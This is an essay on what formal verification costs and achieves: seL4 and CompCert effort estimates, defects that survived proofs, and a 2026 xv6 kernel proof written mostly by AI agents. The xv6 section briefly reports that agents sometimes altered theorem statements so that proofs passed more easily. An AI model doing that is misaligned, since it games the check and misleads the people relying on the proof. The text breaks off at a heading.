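The 2014 paper gives a cost of $362 per line of code, or about $3.1 million in all, while Klein's earlier paper gives $700 per line. Almost all the difference comes from the assumed price of labour, which works out at about $139,000 per person-year in the 2014 paper and about $244,000 in Klein's. The effort behind the two figures differs by only 10%.

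Estimates of the cost of repeating the work also differ. Klein and colleagues calculate $127 a line from their figure of 8 person-years, while *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) gives around $200. The research group published that paper jointly with General Dynamics, a defence contractor that planned to deploy seL4, and several of the paper's authors also worked on Klein and colleagues' 2014 study.

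Without a proof, the same kernel might have taken 4 to 6 person-years. SLOCCount, a tool that estimates effort from program size, gives 4 for seL4. Developers in Karlsruhe, who had already built one kernel, spent about 6 on Pistachio, an unverified microkernel of the same family. The verified kernel therefore took about four to six times as much work, or two to three times excluding the work on reusable tools. If the estimate for repeating the project is right, a repeat would take 1.3 to 2 times as much work as an unverified kernel.

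Heiser's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) also puts seL4's cost at 2 to 3 times Pistachio's. Heiser, who leads the group in Sydney, adds that Pistachio's figure leaves out years of later debugging. That is fair, but seL4's figure also leaves out later work, since the team has had to update the proof whenever it changed the kernel.

A 2012 article gave a much higher ratio, claiming that seL4's method cost 25 times as much as development with no verification, testing or quality assurance. Toby suspected that its author had compared the old figure of 25 person-years with a rule of thumb that one person can write a simple kernel in a year. He thought the comparison meaningless, because someone who didn't care about quality could write one in much less than a year.

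The team prefers to compare seL4 with other software that must be highly trustworthy. By an industry rule of thumb, a program that meets level 6 of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, costs $1,000 a line. That level does not require a proof about the code. Klein admits that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because certification involves more than verification and deals mainly with security. By a rough calculation from its annual budget, the Space Shuttle's software cost about $2,200 for each line that NASA changed. The seL4 team managed about 380 lines per person-year, compared with 160 for the Shuttle team and 8,400 for Praxis on Tokeneer.

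### What the proof found that testing had missed

Before the code proof began in earnest, students were using the kernel in projects and developers were adapting it to Intel's x86 processors. They found 16 of the 160 known defects in the C code, and the code proof then found the other 144. The team's earlier article *seL4* (2010) instead reports that the proof found all 160 defects, 16 of which had also turned up in testing, early use and static analysis.

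The proof found an impressive nine out of ten defects, but a serious test campaign would surely have found more than the 16 that testing did. The kinds of defect are more informative than the proportion. Most were typing errors, misread specifications, or places a programmer had forgotten to update. In one case, the hardware signalled "no interrupt" with the value 255, but one line of code checked for zero. Many of these simple mistakes could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Simple typing errors were also surprisingly common in the executable specification, which the team had tested relatively well.

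None of the 160 defects was a flaw in an algorithm, because the design proof had already dealt with those. That proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Roughly half of them, or about 250, fixed mistakes in the algorithms or the design before the code proof, such as a missing check on a user's input. The rest only made the proof easier. A failed proof step shows only that two descriptions disagree, so people had to decide which was wrong, and it was often the specification.

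### Changing a program after proving it

The seL4 team checks all its proofs automatically after every change to the kernel, much as other teams rerun their tests. A change that breaks a proof doesn't necessarily introduce a defect, but somebody has to repair the proof before the kernel counts as verified again.

For small optimisations, a day of programming led to two or three days of proof. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to prove correct. In one case, the invariants saved work by showing that a twenty-line optimisation needed only a single line.

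Larger changes took a lot of work, and their size did not predict how much. To turn a limited early kernel into the full one, the developers added interrupts, address spaces and the tables that map memory on ARM processors. They changed 12% of the Haskell code and added another 37%. Updating the proof took 1.5 to 2 person-years, or about 32% of the effort spent on verification up to then.

Another addition was much smaller, changing less than 5% of the code. In seL4, a program may do something only if it holds a capability, a token that names an object and the rights to it. The developers added a new kind, the reply capability, so that a program could answer requests more efficiently. But this violated assumptions that the proof made throughout about capabilities, and repairing the proof took about one person-year, or 17% of the original effort. Per line of code, that was at least three times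 as much work as the original proof.

Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, connects this case with a 1979 critique of verification by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis. They argued that real programs keep changing, and that there was no reason to expect a modified program to be easier to verify than the original. seL4 is evidence against the strong form of that claim, since the two largest repairs took about a sixth and a third of the earlier effort. But the critics were right that a small edit can require a lot of new proof. The seL4 developers now try out changes in a separate copy of the kernel and discuss them with the verification team before adopting them.

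Verification removes one common reason for changing code. According to the 2010 article, a verified kernel needs no more fixes for implementation bugs, but this is true only as far as the proof's assumptions hold.

### What the team proved later

Between 2009 and 2014 the team added several proofs to the original one, at a cost of about 8.5 person-years.

The addition that took the least work was meant to improve speed. Programs on a microkernel constantly send each other messages, so the developers wrote a fast path, 287 lines of C that handle the most common messages in as few steps as possible. Proving that it behaves exactly like the ordinary code took one experienced engineer about five months of work.

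Proving seL4's security took 4.1 person-years. The team proved integrity, meaning that a program can't alter anything it has no right to alter, in 7.4 person-months. They could work with the short abstract specification because the refinement proof guarantees that the C code has the same property. They estimate that a direct proof about the C code would have taken ten times as long.

Confidentiality, which means that a program can't learn what it has no right to know, was harder to prove, partly because the abstract specification let the kernel run any ready thread next. A kernel could leak a secret by running thread C if some hidden bit is 1 and thread D if it is 0. Either choice would meet the specification, but a program watching the order could read the bit. The team therefore had to rewrite the specification to remove such choices, and then update the existing proofs. This took 18.5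 person-months, almost as much as the 20.4 spent on the confidentiality proofs. Changing the scheduler took another 1.8.

The security proofs together cost $78 a line. They also revealed ways information could leak if someone misconfigured the kernel, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years.

Extending the proof to the compiled program took two more person-years. The original proof was about the C source, but a processor runs the binary code that a compiler produces from it. The team built a tool to prove automatically that each compiled function matches its C source. It worked for the original verified code when the compiler used a modest level of optimisation, which typically made the kernel 15 to 25% slower than the usual, higher level. At the higher level, the tool succeeded for 214 of 266 functions.

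The last 2 person-years went into developing a formal language for describing which programs hold which capabilities, so that engineers can prove a system starts with the access rights they intended.

By 2014 the seL4 proofs covered two generations of ARM processors. The x86 version was still unverified, and a multiprocessor version was experimental. The proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines.

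### CompCert

The seL4 team could instead have used a compiler already proved correct. When they tried one, CompCert, the verified kernel crashed at first because the scripts that combined its compiled parts relied on the way GCC, the usual compiler, behaved.

*Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes CompCert as a compiler from a large subset of C to PowerPC instructions. Leroy used the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, both to write the compiler and to prove it correct. He proved semantic preservation, which means that if CompCert produces compiled code for a program, anything that code does is something the source program could have done. C leaves some choices open, such as which of two functions in a sum to call first, and the compiled code may make either choice.

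CompCert's guarantee applies only to source programs whose behaviour the C standard defines. seL4's developers deliberately broke the standard in places by treating plain integers as memory addresses. CompCert translated those lines as they expected, but its theorem did not cover them. This was one reason they built their own tool for checking the binary code.

CompCert doesn't translate C in one step. According to the slides of Leroy's talk *Verifying a compiler* (2011), it goes through ten translations, each into a language slightly closer to the processor's. One of them is register allocation. Earlier stages use as many variables as they like, but a processor has only a few registers, the places where it keeps values while computing. The compiler must decide which variables can share one. Take this fragment:

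1. t = a + b
2. u = t × 2
3. return u + a

A processor with two registers, R1 and R2, can run it if a stays in R1 while b, t and u take turns in R2:

1. R2 = R1 + R2
2. R2 = R2 × 2
3. return R2 + R1

With a = 3 and b = 4, both versions return 17. The registered version overwrites b on its first line, which is harmless because nothing reads b again.

Proving that this works for every program requires a relation between the two versions, as for seL4. Here the relation is that every variable the program will still read has its correct value in its register. Suppose this holds before an instruction that computes z from x and y. The instruction reads x and y, so their registers hold the right values, and the result is right. Writing the result into z's register could break the relation only if that register also held another variable the program still needs, and the compiler has to rule that out.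 So the relation also holds after the instruction. A similar argument for each other kind of instruction covers programs of any length, including their loops.

If the compiler had put t in R1, the first line would have overwritten a, and the program would have returned 21. The proof would fail at that step, because a is still needed and R1 no longer holds 3.

The seL4 team matched each step of the detailed system to a step in the abstract one. CompCert's proof works in the opposite direction, matching each step of the source program to the compiled code. This is enough if the compiled code can behave in only one way, because code that must do what the source does then can't do anything else. Once each translation has its own proof, the proofs combine into one that covers the whole sequence of translations.

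The 2009 version of CompCert had 42,000 lines of Coq. Donaldson divides these into about 6,000 lines for the compiler, 4,000 that define the languages involved, and 32,000 of proof. Leroy's 2011 slides give 50,000 lines and four person-years. Later descriptions give roughly 100,000 lines and six person-years, for a compiler that supported several more kinds of processor. Those two numbers may not describe the same version, since they would mean that the second 50,000 lines took half as much work as the first.

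CompCert has no obvious unverified counterpart to compare it with. If the compiler still made up a seventh of the Coq code in 2011, it had about 7,000 lines. SLOCCount's standard formulas give 1.6 to 3.2 person-years for an ordinary program of that length, depending on how demanding the software is. Leroy's 4 person-years were 1.3 to 2.5 times that estimate. The comparison is crude, because a line of Coq usually does more than a line of C, and a conventional compiler with the same features would probably be longer.

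### Lines of proof are a poor measure of effort

In both projects, the proof is much longer than the program. The figure usually cited for seL4 is 200,000 lines of Isabelle. *Proof Statistics*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, describes all of them as manually written. But according to Heiser's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), the total includes proofs that software generated, and people wrote 165,000 lines. That is about 19 lines of proof for each line of C, compared with about five for each line of the compiler in CompCert.

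Heiser argues that the ratio doesn't show that seL4 was four times harder to prove per line, or that later projects with lower ratios found more efficient methods, because it leaves out how much people proved. He gives the example of a function that sorts a list of numbers. One could prove that the output has the right length and is in order, but a function that always returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. One could add that every number in the output must come from the input, but a function that turned 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1 would still pass. To describe sorting fully, the specification must also require each number to occur as often in the output as in the input. Each stronger specification needs a longer proof for the same code.

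Heiser therefore compares the lengths of the specifications too. The table shows four of his systems, in thousands of lines.

| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof per line of code | Proof per line of specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 14 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 9.5 |

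seL4 has the longest proof for its code, but CertiKOS has the longest for its specification. Heiser thinks the last column misleading as well. A 2015 study by Matichuk and colleagues, which included the seL4 proofs, found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. Dividing by the square of the specification's length gives 6.9 for seL4 and 8.3 for SeKVM, so on this measure seL4's proof was slightly shorter than one would expect from SeKVM's. With so few systems, though, none of these rankings means much. Ironclad also had more help from software, which found much of its proof automatically.

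The effort of verification can fall much more than the ratio of proof to code. In his 2016 post, Heiser described BilbyFS, a file system that his colleagues wrote in a language designed for verification. They wrote 7,500 lines of proof to verify two of its functions, which total about 500 lines of code. That is 15 lines of proof per line of code, about a fifth less than for seL4. But the effort was 0.6 person-years per thousand lines of code, almost 60% less than the 1.4 for seL4.

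The square law also suggests why a compiler might take less work to prove correct than a kernel. If the specification splits into k equal and independent parts, each part needs a proof only 1/k² as long as the original, and all the proofs together are 1/k as long. CompCert's translations are nearly independent, because each one depends on the others only through the definitions of its source and target languages. Heiser doubts that anyone could divide seL4 in this way. He says a microkernel is what remains after its designers have taken out all the easy parts, and that almost everything left is connected to everything else.

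## Which defects survive a proof?

The proofs of seL4 and CompCert each cover part of a program, under stated assumptions. Researchers have since searched these and other verified programs for defects and found dozens. In every case below, the proved code met its specification. The defects were in unproved code, in the assumptions and specifications, or in the proof tools, or they involved properties that nobody had tried to prove.

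### Compilers tested against each other

Researchers can compare CompCert directly with compilers that have no proof by running the same tests on all of them. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) did this with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the majority's, they presumed that compiler was wrong.

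Comparing compilers' output works only if the test program has a single meaning. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, such as overflowing a signed integer, and in 52 other cases it allows more than one behaviour. Two correct compilers can produce different results for a program that depends on any of these. Csmith, which generates the test programs, therefore analyses each fragment as it generates it, discards unsafe ones, and adds checks around risky arithmetic.

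A majority vote also fails if compilers share mistakes, as the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. But Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. They suggest that most compiler defects are in stages that work on an internal form of the program, and that these forms differ a lot between compilers.

In three years they reported more than 325 defects to 11 development teams, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC defects top priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For example, one version of GCC produced code that treated 1 as greater than 255.

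Random programs look nothing like the ones people write, so compiler developers argue about whether defects found by random testing matter. A reader's comment under Lipton (2019), *A Clever Way To Find Compiler Bugs*, cites a study by Marcozzi and colleagues in which these defects changed the compiled code in 8% of the software package builds examined, compared with 2% for defects that users had reported.

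CompCert had defects too. Version 1.6 mistranslated the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and should give 1. The compiled code gave 0, apparently because it treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. This defect and five like it were in the then-unverified front end, the part that reads the C program. Leroy later extended the proof to cover such conversions.

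Two more defects arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit. One of the processor's instructions stores a distance in memory using 16 bits, so the distance can't go below −32,768, but CompCert produced an instruction with a distance of −44,432. The assembler, the separate program that turns instructions into binary code, rejected it, so nobody got a faulty program.

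By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in the study for which Csmith could find no mistranslation, although Yang and colleagues had spent about six years of processor time looking. All the other compilers had defects in their middle stages, where most optimisation happens, but nobody found any in CompCert's.

Regehr, a member of the Csmith team, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, which had a new and difficult optimisation. He found no mistranslation in either version. By the rule for failure-free tests, a million successes show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in a million such programs would be mistranslated.

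Regehr tested GCC and Clang, LLVM's C compiler, with their optimisers switched off. Both also passed the second test, and GCC failed only once in the first. He expected them to mistranslate a few programs in a million with the optimisers on. CompCert's advantage in these tests was therefore that it could optimise without losing reliability. Two million tests alone would not show that it was more reliable than a compiler that barely optimises.

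### Where the defects were

Compilers have unusually many rivals that do the same job. For other verified programs, people have had to look for defects more directly. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months examining IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which all had machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers. The rules that keep the servers consistent, called protocols, are notoriously hard to implement.

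Fonseca and colleagues read the code and tested it with a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages and interrupted writes to disk. They also checked for defects that people had found in similar systems that had no proofs. They found 16 defects, eight in Verdi and four in each of the others. The systems' developers confirmed or fixed nearly all of them.

The best record of defects in seL4 is the developers' release notes. The notes for kernel versions 13 (seL4, 2024), 14 (seL4, 2025) and 16 (seL4, 2026) cover six security defects in total.

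The table sorts these defects by cause. The CompCert column includes three crashes because Fonseca and colleagues report that Csmith found 11 defects in CompCert.

| Cause | CompCert (Csmith) | seL4 (versions 13, 14 and 16) | Three distributed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved code departing from its specification | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unproved code | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| False assumption about the hardware | 2 | 3 | 0 |
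| Wrong or missing specification | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Defective proof tools | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Property outside the proof | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Some defects could go in more than one row. Much of the unproved code failed because its programmers made a false assumption about the network or the disk. These count here as defects in unproved code because the code is what needs to be fixed.

### Unproved code

A verified server still needs some unverified code to connect it to the network and the disk. The programmers who wrote this code for Verdi assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request. When the call returned only part of one, the server crashed. Verdi also saved a snapshot after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk. A crash between the two steps would lose the data, even though surviving crashes is a main purpose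 of such a system.

Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but the connecting code sent messages by a method that can lose or repeat them. Suppose one user stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request", and a second user sees the request and stores "Reply". If the network delivers the first message twice, the old "NA" can overwrite "Request". A third user would then see a reply to a request that does not seem to exist, which Chapar's protocol was supposed to prevent.

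Fonseca and colleagues explain that unproved code is much weaker because a single programming mistake can make it fail, while proved code can fail only if a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, hides the first. The parts where they found defects typically had only a few hundred lines, so people could test them thoroughly with little effort. After finding the 16 defects, they built a testing kit that could detect 13 of them.

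Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, found that most of CompCert's later defects were also at its edge, in the last stage, where unverified code expands the compiler's output and prints it as text for the assembler. For one rare instruction, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third, this code printed the numbers in the wrong order. In CompCert-KVX, an offshoot for another processor, it printed "and" instead of "nand", which gives the opposite result. A third defect could make programs copy memory incorrectly on four kinds of processor, without any warning from the compiler or assembler.

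CompCert's front end also had problems. In C, an inner variable can have the same name as an outer one, and the inner one takes precedence. When a program had an outer list of three bytes and an inner list of four, both called t, CompCert used the outer one to calculate the size of another list, which made that list one byte too short.

Monniaux and Boulmé describe these defects as common software engineering problems that systematic testing could solve. They found no defects in the mechanisms that translate the proved code into a running program or link it to other code, although academic researchers have worked hard to remove the need to trust those mechanisms. Researchers' interests may have drawn effort away from the parts that had defects.

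seL4 can be built in many configurations, and the proofs cover only some of them. Three of its six security defects were programming mistakes in unverified configurations. In one, the kernel kept faulty records of virtual processors on x86 machines, which let a program with the right permissions crash the whole system. This defect was present from version 4 to version 13. Another, fixed in July 2026, was worse. If a virtual machine and the program managing it were both malicious, they could together run any code they liked with the kernel's full privileges.

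The third was an invalid memory access on multiprocessor machines. Someone argued in a reply on the seL4 mailing list that verification would have found it, which is plausible because the proof has to show that the kernel never follows an invalid address. According to the notes for version 16, several of its fixes also came from the team's work on extending proofs to new configurations.

### False assumptions about hardware

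The other three security defects in seL4 involved the hardware, and two of them affected verified configurations. A processor keeps copies of recently used memory in a cache, and programs sometimes ask the kernel to clean it. On 32-bit Arm processors, if a program made this request for memory that was no longer accessible, the processor reported an error while the kernel was running, and the system crashed. According to seL4's notes, this affected every version before version 16. The proof could not reveal the problem because it assumed that cache operations were correct.

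Trustworthy Systems had warned that faults might remain in cache handling, handwritten assembly code and the code that starts the kernel, though it said that people had thoroughly reviewed these parts. This defect was in one of them, and the review had missed it. Version 13 had already fixed a similar crash on 64-bit Arm processors, triggered by a request to clear the cache for memory that the program could read but not write, according to the seL4 mailing list's *Potential vulnerabilities* thread. The 32-bit defect lasted another two years. The Shuttle team searched for similar mistakes after each repair, and doing the same here might have found the defect sooner.

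In practice, few programs could have exploited the 32-bit crash. Doing so required permission to rearrange memory, which the usual frameworks for building systems on seL4 don't give their components.

The other hardware defect was in context switching. When the kernel switches from one thread to another, it saves the processor's registers and restores them later. On some Arm configurations it omitted one register, so a guest operating system could overwrite a value that another was about to read. The damage was limited, but the defect breached integrity, which the team had proved for seL4 on the assumption that switching worked.

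A false assumption can also remain harmless for years and then cause errors when somebody changes the program. CompCert's description of each processor must state which registers an operation overwrites. Monniaux and Boulmé report several mistakes in these descriptions, across three kinds of processor. The mistakes led to no faulty code, apparently because CompCert never kept lasting values in those registers.

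One of these registers held the return address, the place where the program continues after a function ends. Normally a function saves this address first, in case something overwrites it. An optimisation could skip this step for functions that call no others. CompCert's developers could have added that optimisation for the affected processors and given a valid proof of it based on the wrong description, and the compiler would have started producing programs that jump to the wrong place.

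Proving more properties of CompCert would not correct such a description. Monniaux and Boulmé recommend comparing it with the actual processor's behaviour. They point to a formal description of an Arm processor already tested against Arm's own test suite. CompCert can't use that description directly, because CompCert describes the machine more abstractly.

### Wrong or missing specifications

IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request exactly once. A server can receive the same request twice, because networks sometimes duplicate messages and clients resend requests that seem to have failed. If the request is to add one to a counter, the counter should still go up by only one.

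IronFleet's code handled this correctly, but Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that it no longer did, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not consider it a defect, because they understood the property they had set out to prove as not including this requirement. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Whether or not the gap counts as a defect, users who expected the usual guarantee would have been misled.

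Chapar had a simpler mistake in an example program, which was meant to check that anyone who could see a post announcing a photo could also see the photo. The program checked the post instead of the photo, and did so only after it had already found the post, so the check could never fail.

Neither specification mistake caused a wrong result. Such defects are hard to count because programmers often do the sensible thing even when the specification doesn't require it, so tests don't fail. The table lists two specification defects and ten defects in unproved code, but it probably misses a larger share of the specification defects. People may also disagree about whether something is a specification defect, as Symbolic Software and Cryspen did.

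One way to look for defects that survive a proof is to damage the program on purpose and check whether it still passes verification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disabled random pieces of IronFleet's code. They tried it on three functions. Depending on the function, it needed an average of between 18 and about 8,000 attempts to find a change that removed the protection against duplicates and still passed. A person has to choose the functions and decide whether a damaged program that passes is acceptable or the specification is too weak.

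### Defective tools

In IronFleet, two tool defects together caused every program to pass verification, including one that asserted something false. The package came with a 64-bit prover and 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed as soon as it started. The verifier then printed two messages, one giving the number of errors found and the other reporting the crash. The program that managed the process read only the first message, which listed zero errors because the prover had not run, and reported success.

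A third defect made the verifier report success if a user interrupted it. All three were in the software around the prover, and Fonseca and colleagues found none in the parts that do the logical reasoning. They suggest testing the tools on a few programs that should fail verification, which takes little work and would have exposed the first two defects.

Proof assistants have logical defects too. Researchers cited by Monniaux and Boulmé found that about one critical bug a year had been discovered in Coq. One let users prove a falsehood by defining a type with more than 255 cases. Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally trigger such a bug in a way that let a subtly wrong optimisation through and escaped both inspection and testing. This argument is reasonable for people trying to write correct proofs, but it doesn't apply to someone searching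 for any proof the checker will accept.

A verified program may also depend on its compiler. In version 16, seL4's developers had to deal with a defect in GCC 14.2 that mistranslated the yield call on RISC-V processors. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, the team has checked the compiled kernel against its C source for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors. On other processors, users of verified configurations still have to trust the compiler.

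### Properties outside the proof

A program can meet its specification and still run out of memory. When a Verdi server comes back from being offline, the leading server lists the requests that server missed. Verdi's proof covered the contents of the list but not the memory needed to build it. The function that built the list called itself once for each entry, and each call used more of the stack, a limited area of memory. If the returning server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the stack overflowed and the leader crashed. Another server would then become leader and could crash the same way, until the whole system was down.

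CompCert's theorem applies only when the compiler produces code. In a comment on Regehr's post, Leroy thanked him for finding "a bunch of nasty missing cases" in which CompCert stopped with an internal error, none of which violated the theorem. A reader of Lipton's article considered such failures acceptable for a compiler, since a programmer notices when it stops and can report the problem, but not for software that controls a rocket in flight.

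Timing is harder to bring into a proof. The Meltdown and Spectre attacks exploit processors that guess what a program will do next and start doing it early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in the cache. Reading memory already in the cache takes less time, so an attacker can work out secret data by measuring how long reads take.

seL4's list of releases shows that the developers added defences against both attacks on x86 processors in version 9. The x86 kernel was unverified, but a proof like the one for Arm would not have prevented the attacks. seL4's list of known caveats says that the Arm proof does not cover cache management. Without a model of what the cache contains or how long a read takes, a theorem about who can read which data has no bearing on data that leaks through timing.

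People can prove some properties of this kind separately. Trustworthy Systems calculated verified upper limits on how long seL4's operations take on one Arm processor. These limits help engineers whose systems must respond in time, but they don't rule out leaks, because two operations can both finish within the limit and still take different times.

### How much the proofs removed

Proof appears to have nearly eliminated the kind of defect it covers. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol defects in the three verified systems and found none. For comparison, they sampled a year of defect reports from four widely used distributed systems without proofs and found 12 protocol defects, with at least one in each system.

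The four other systems were much larger and had many more users, so Fonseca and colleagues decline to compare the totals. Only 12 of the 555 defects sampled from these mature systems, about 2%, were in the protocols, which are the part such a proof addresses and perhaps the hardest part of a distributed system to get right. Another 390, or 70%, were in the tools for managing the systems and the code for storing data on each server. The verified prototypes had few such features.

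Proof looks more effective for compilers. Csmith found large numbers of defects in the optimising stages of GCC and LLVM, and CompCert's proof covers its own optimising stages. Some of that difference comes from the test, because Yang and colleagues designed Csmith to find defects in those stages. Monniaux and Boulmé say that CompCert's releases have had many orders of magnitude fewer known defects than ordinary compilers. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the proof because CompCert has far fewer features and users, but the Csmith results don't depend on the number of users.

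The latest search for defects in seL4 fits the same pattern. According to its announcement, seL4 17.0.0 concentrated on problems in unverified configurations and on an audit of code in verified configurations that the proofs don't cover. The announcement thanks Anthropic, whose models had found hundreds of vulnerabilities in Firefox, for reporting some of these problems.

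## How much have AI agents shortened the work of proof?

The two proofs about seL4 took 11 of the 23 person-years its team spent. In 2026 two researchers verified a kernel of similar size in 102 days. AI agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs by themselves, wrote nearly all the proof. The researchers still had to work out what to prove and how to divide it up, and watch for proofs that passed only because an agent had changed the statement to make it easier to prove.

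### A small Unix kernel in 102 days

xv6 is a teaching operating system modelled on Unix. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, somewhat fewer than seL4, but it does more. It includes a file system and device drivers, and it runs on several processor cores at once. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe how they verified it in Rocq with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

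The main theorem restricts what can appear on the console. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors, such as a failure to start the program because memory has run out. The theorem also covers searching files, chaining commands, and losing power at any moment. If the user overwrites the command shell with junk, the theorem no longer restricts what the console shows, but the kernel's data stay consistent.

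This is a safety property, so it rules out wrong behaviour without requiring any right behaviour. A kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. Running xv6 shows that it does print, but there is no proof that every program eventually gets its turn (liveness) or that one program can't learn another's secrets (non-interference). The seL4 team did prove non-interference for its kernel.

When several cores are running, the proof has to hold for every order in which their steps could interleave. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used concurrent separation logic, in which each piece of memory has an owner at every point in the proof. Suppose several cores add to a shared counter protected by a lock. While the lock is free, it owns the counter. A function that acquires the lock takes ownership of the counter, so no other core can touch the counter until the function releases the lock. The proof can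 then treat loading, adding and storing as if nothing else were running. Because the proofs for all the cores follow the same rules, they combine into one proof that covers every order.

This method also exposes defects. Each xv6 process has a field that records its parent, and one lock protects all these fields. The function that cleans up after a dead process changed the field while holding a different lock. The proof failed there because the function did not own the field.

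The theorem is about the kernel's compiled bytes, so nobody has to trust the compiler, but this makes the proof very tedious. For example, the kernel stores a 360-byte record for each process in a row, and it finds a record's position by dividing its distance from the start by 360. Division is slow, so the compiler instead shifts the distance right by three binary places, which divides it by 8, and then multiplies by a huge constant, which divides it by 45 because 64-bit numbers wrap around. Similarly, 4-bit numbers wrap around at 16, so multiplying 12 by 11 gives 132, which wraps to 4, the same as dividing 12 by 3. This works only on exact multiples, so the proof had to show that the distance is always a multiple of 360.

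The work exposed 11 defects in xv6. One was in the search program grep, which silently stopped at any line of 1,023 bytes or more. The other ten were in the kernel, about 1.5 per thousand lines, compared with 18 per thousand in seL4's newly written C code. Some could crash the kernel. Another could lose a file record until the next reboot if one process deleted a file while a second was creating one. One defect went unnoticed because people had tested xv6 only on an emulator, which switched on a setting that the RISC-V standard leaves off.

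### What the agents did and what people did

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. A typical one was "finish the consoleintr proof". The agents ran for a total of 2,153 hours, with up to eight sessions at once. Subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the researchers also rented computers. They lost the logs of about 9% of the sessions, so the true counts are somewhat higher.

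The result was 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Tools generated 331,000 of them, mostly by translating the processor model and the compiled programs, and agents wrote the other 1.27 million. About 725,000 lines concern the kernel, or 109 for each line of its code, compared with 19 for seL4. The ratio is higher partly because the agents spelled out steps that a person would leave to automatic search, since the longer version takes less time to check. When an agent later translated everything into Lean, the proofs were about half as long.

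The agents were good at proving that a function met a clear specification but bad at inventing the concepts that keep specifications short. Their first specifications for the file system described the raw contents of disk blocks and became so complicated that the agents couldn't finish the proofs. They finished after the researchers made them define files and directories as abstract objects. People also had to decide which parts of the kernel owned which data.

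Several large tasks failed at first. An agent would add lemmas and special cases for days without getting closer to the goal, until the researchers stopped it, discarded its work and started again with more precise instructions. Three parts of the project took three attempts each. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say that each time they had not fully understood the problem they were giving the agent. The failures helped them understand it, and attempts took so little effort that they sometimes requested a proof they expected to fail, to find the weak points in a draft specification.

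Agents could do some of the design work by reviewing one another. One agent spent about two days revising a plan for proving the disk cache correct. Two others then reviewed its plans in about ten rounds over a few hours, and the first agent finished the proof about two hours later.

### The comparison with seL4

If both researchers worked full time, 102 days is 0.56 person-years, or about 11,900 verified lines per person-year. The seL4 team managed about 380, so the xv6 rate was 31 times as high. If the researchers also worked every weekend, and a normal year has 220 working days, the effort was 0.93 person-years and the ratio is 19. The seL4 team expected a second, similar kernel to take 8 person-years. The xv6 rate was 7 to 11 times as high as the rate implied by that estimate.

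Some differences make the xv6 project look better than it should:

- It started from a finished kernel. seL4's total includes 2.2 person-years for building one.
- It could use Iris, a library for proofs about concurrent programs that researchers had been developing for over a decade, and an existing mathematical model of the processor. The seL4 team spent 9 person-years on tools and libraries.
- Kaashoek is one of xv6's authors, and he and Zeldovich had verified file systems before.
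- The seL4 proof shows that every system call returns. The xv6 proof does not.

Others make it look worse:

- xv6 runs on several cores and lets interrupts arrive in the middle of kernel code. The verified seL4 runs on one core and mostly ignores interrupts while in the kernel.
- seL4's developers designed it to be easy to verify. xv6's developers did not, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little apart from fixing defects.
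- The xv6 theorem covers assembly code, start-up code and the compiled program. The seL4 team assumed that the first two were correct and later spent another two person-years on the third.
- The 6,657 lines leave out the shell and six other programs that the theorem also covers.
- The two researchers probably had other work to do during those 102 days.

The estimate for a second seL4 is the better baseline because it assumes the reuse of earlier tools, as in the xv6 project. The comparison suggests roughly a tenfold reduction in work, but it rests on a single project run by two experts. Outsiders have had only weeks to look for gaps in the xv6 theorem, whereas people have been examining seL4 since 2009.

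### Security software in Ada/SPARK

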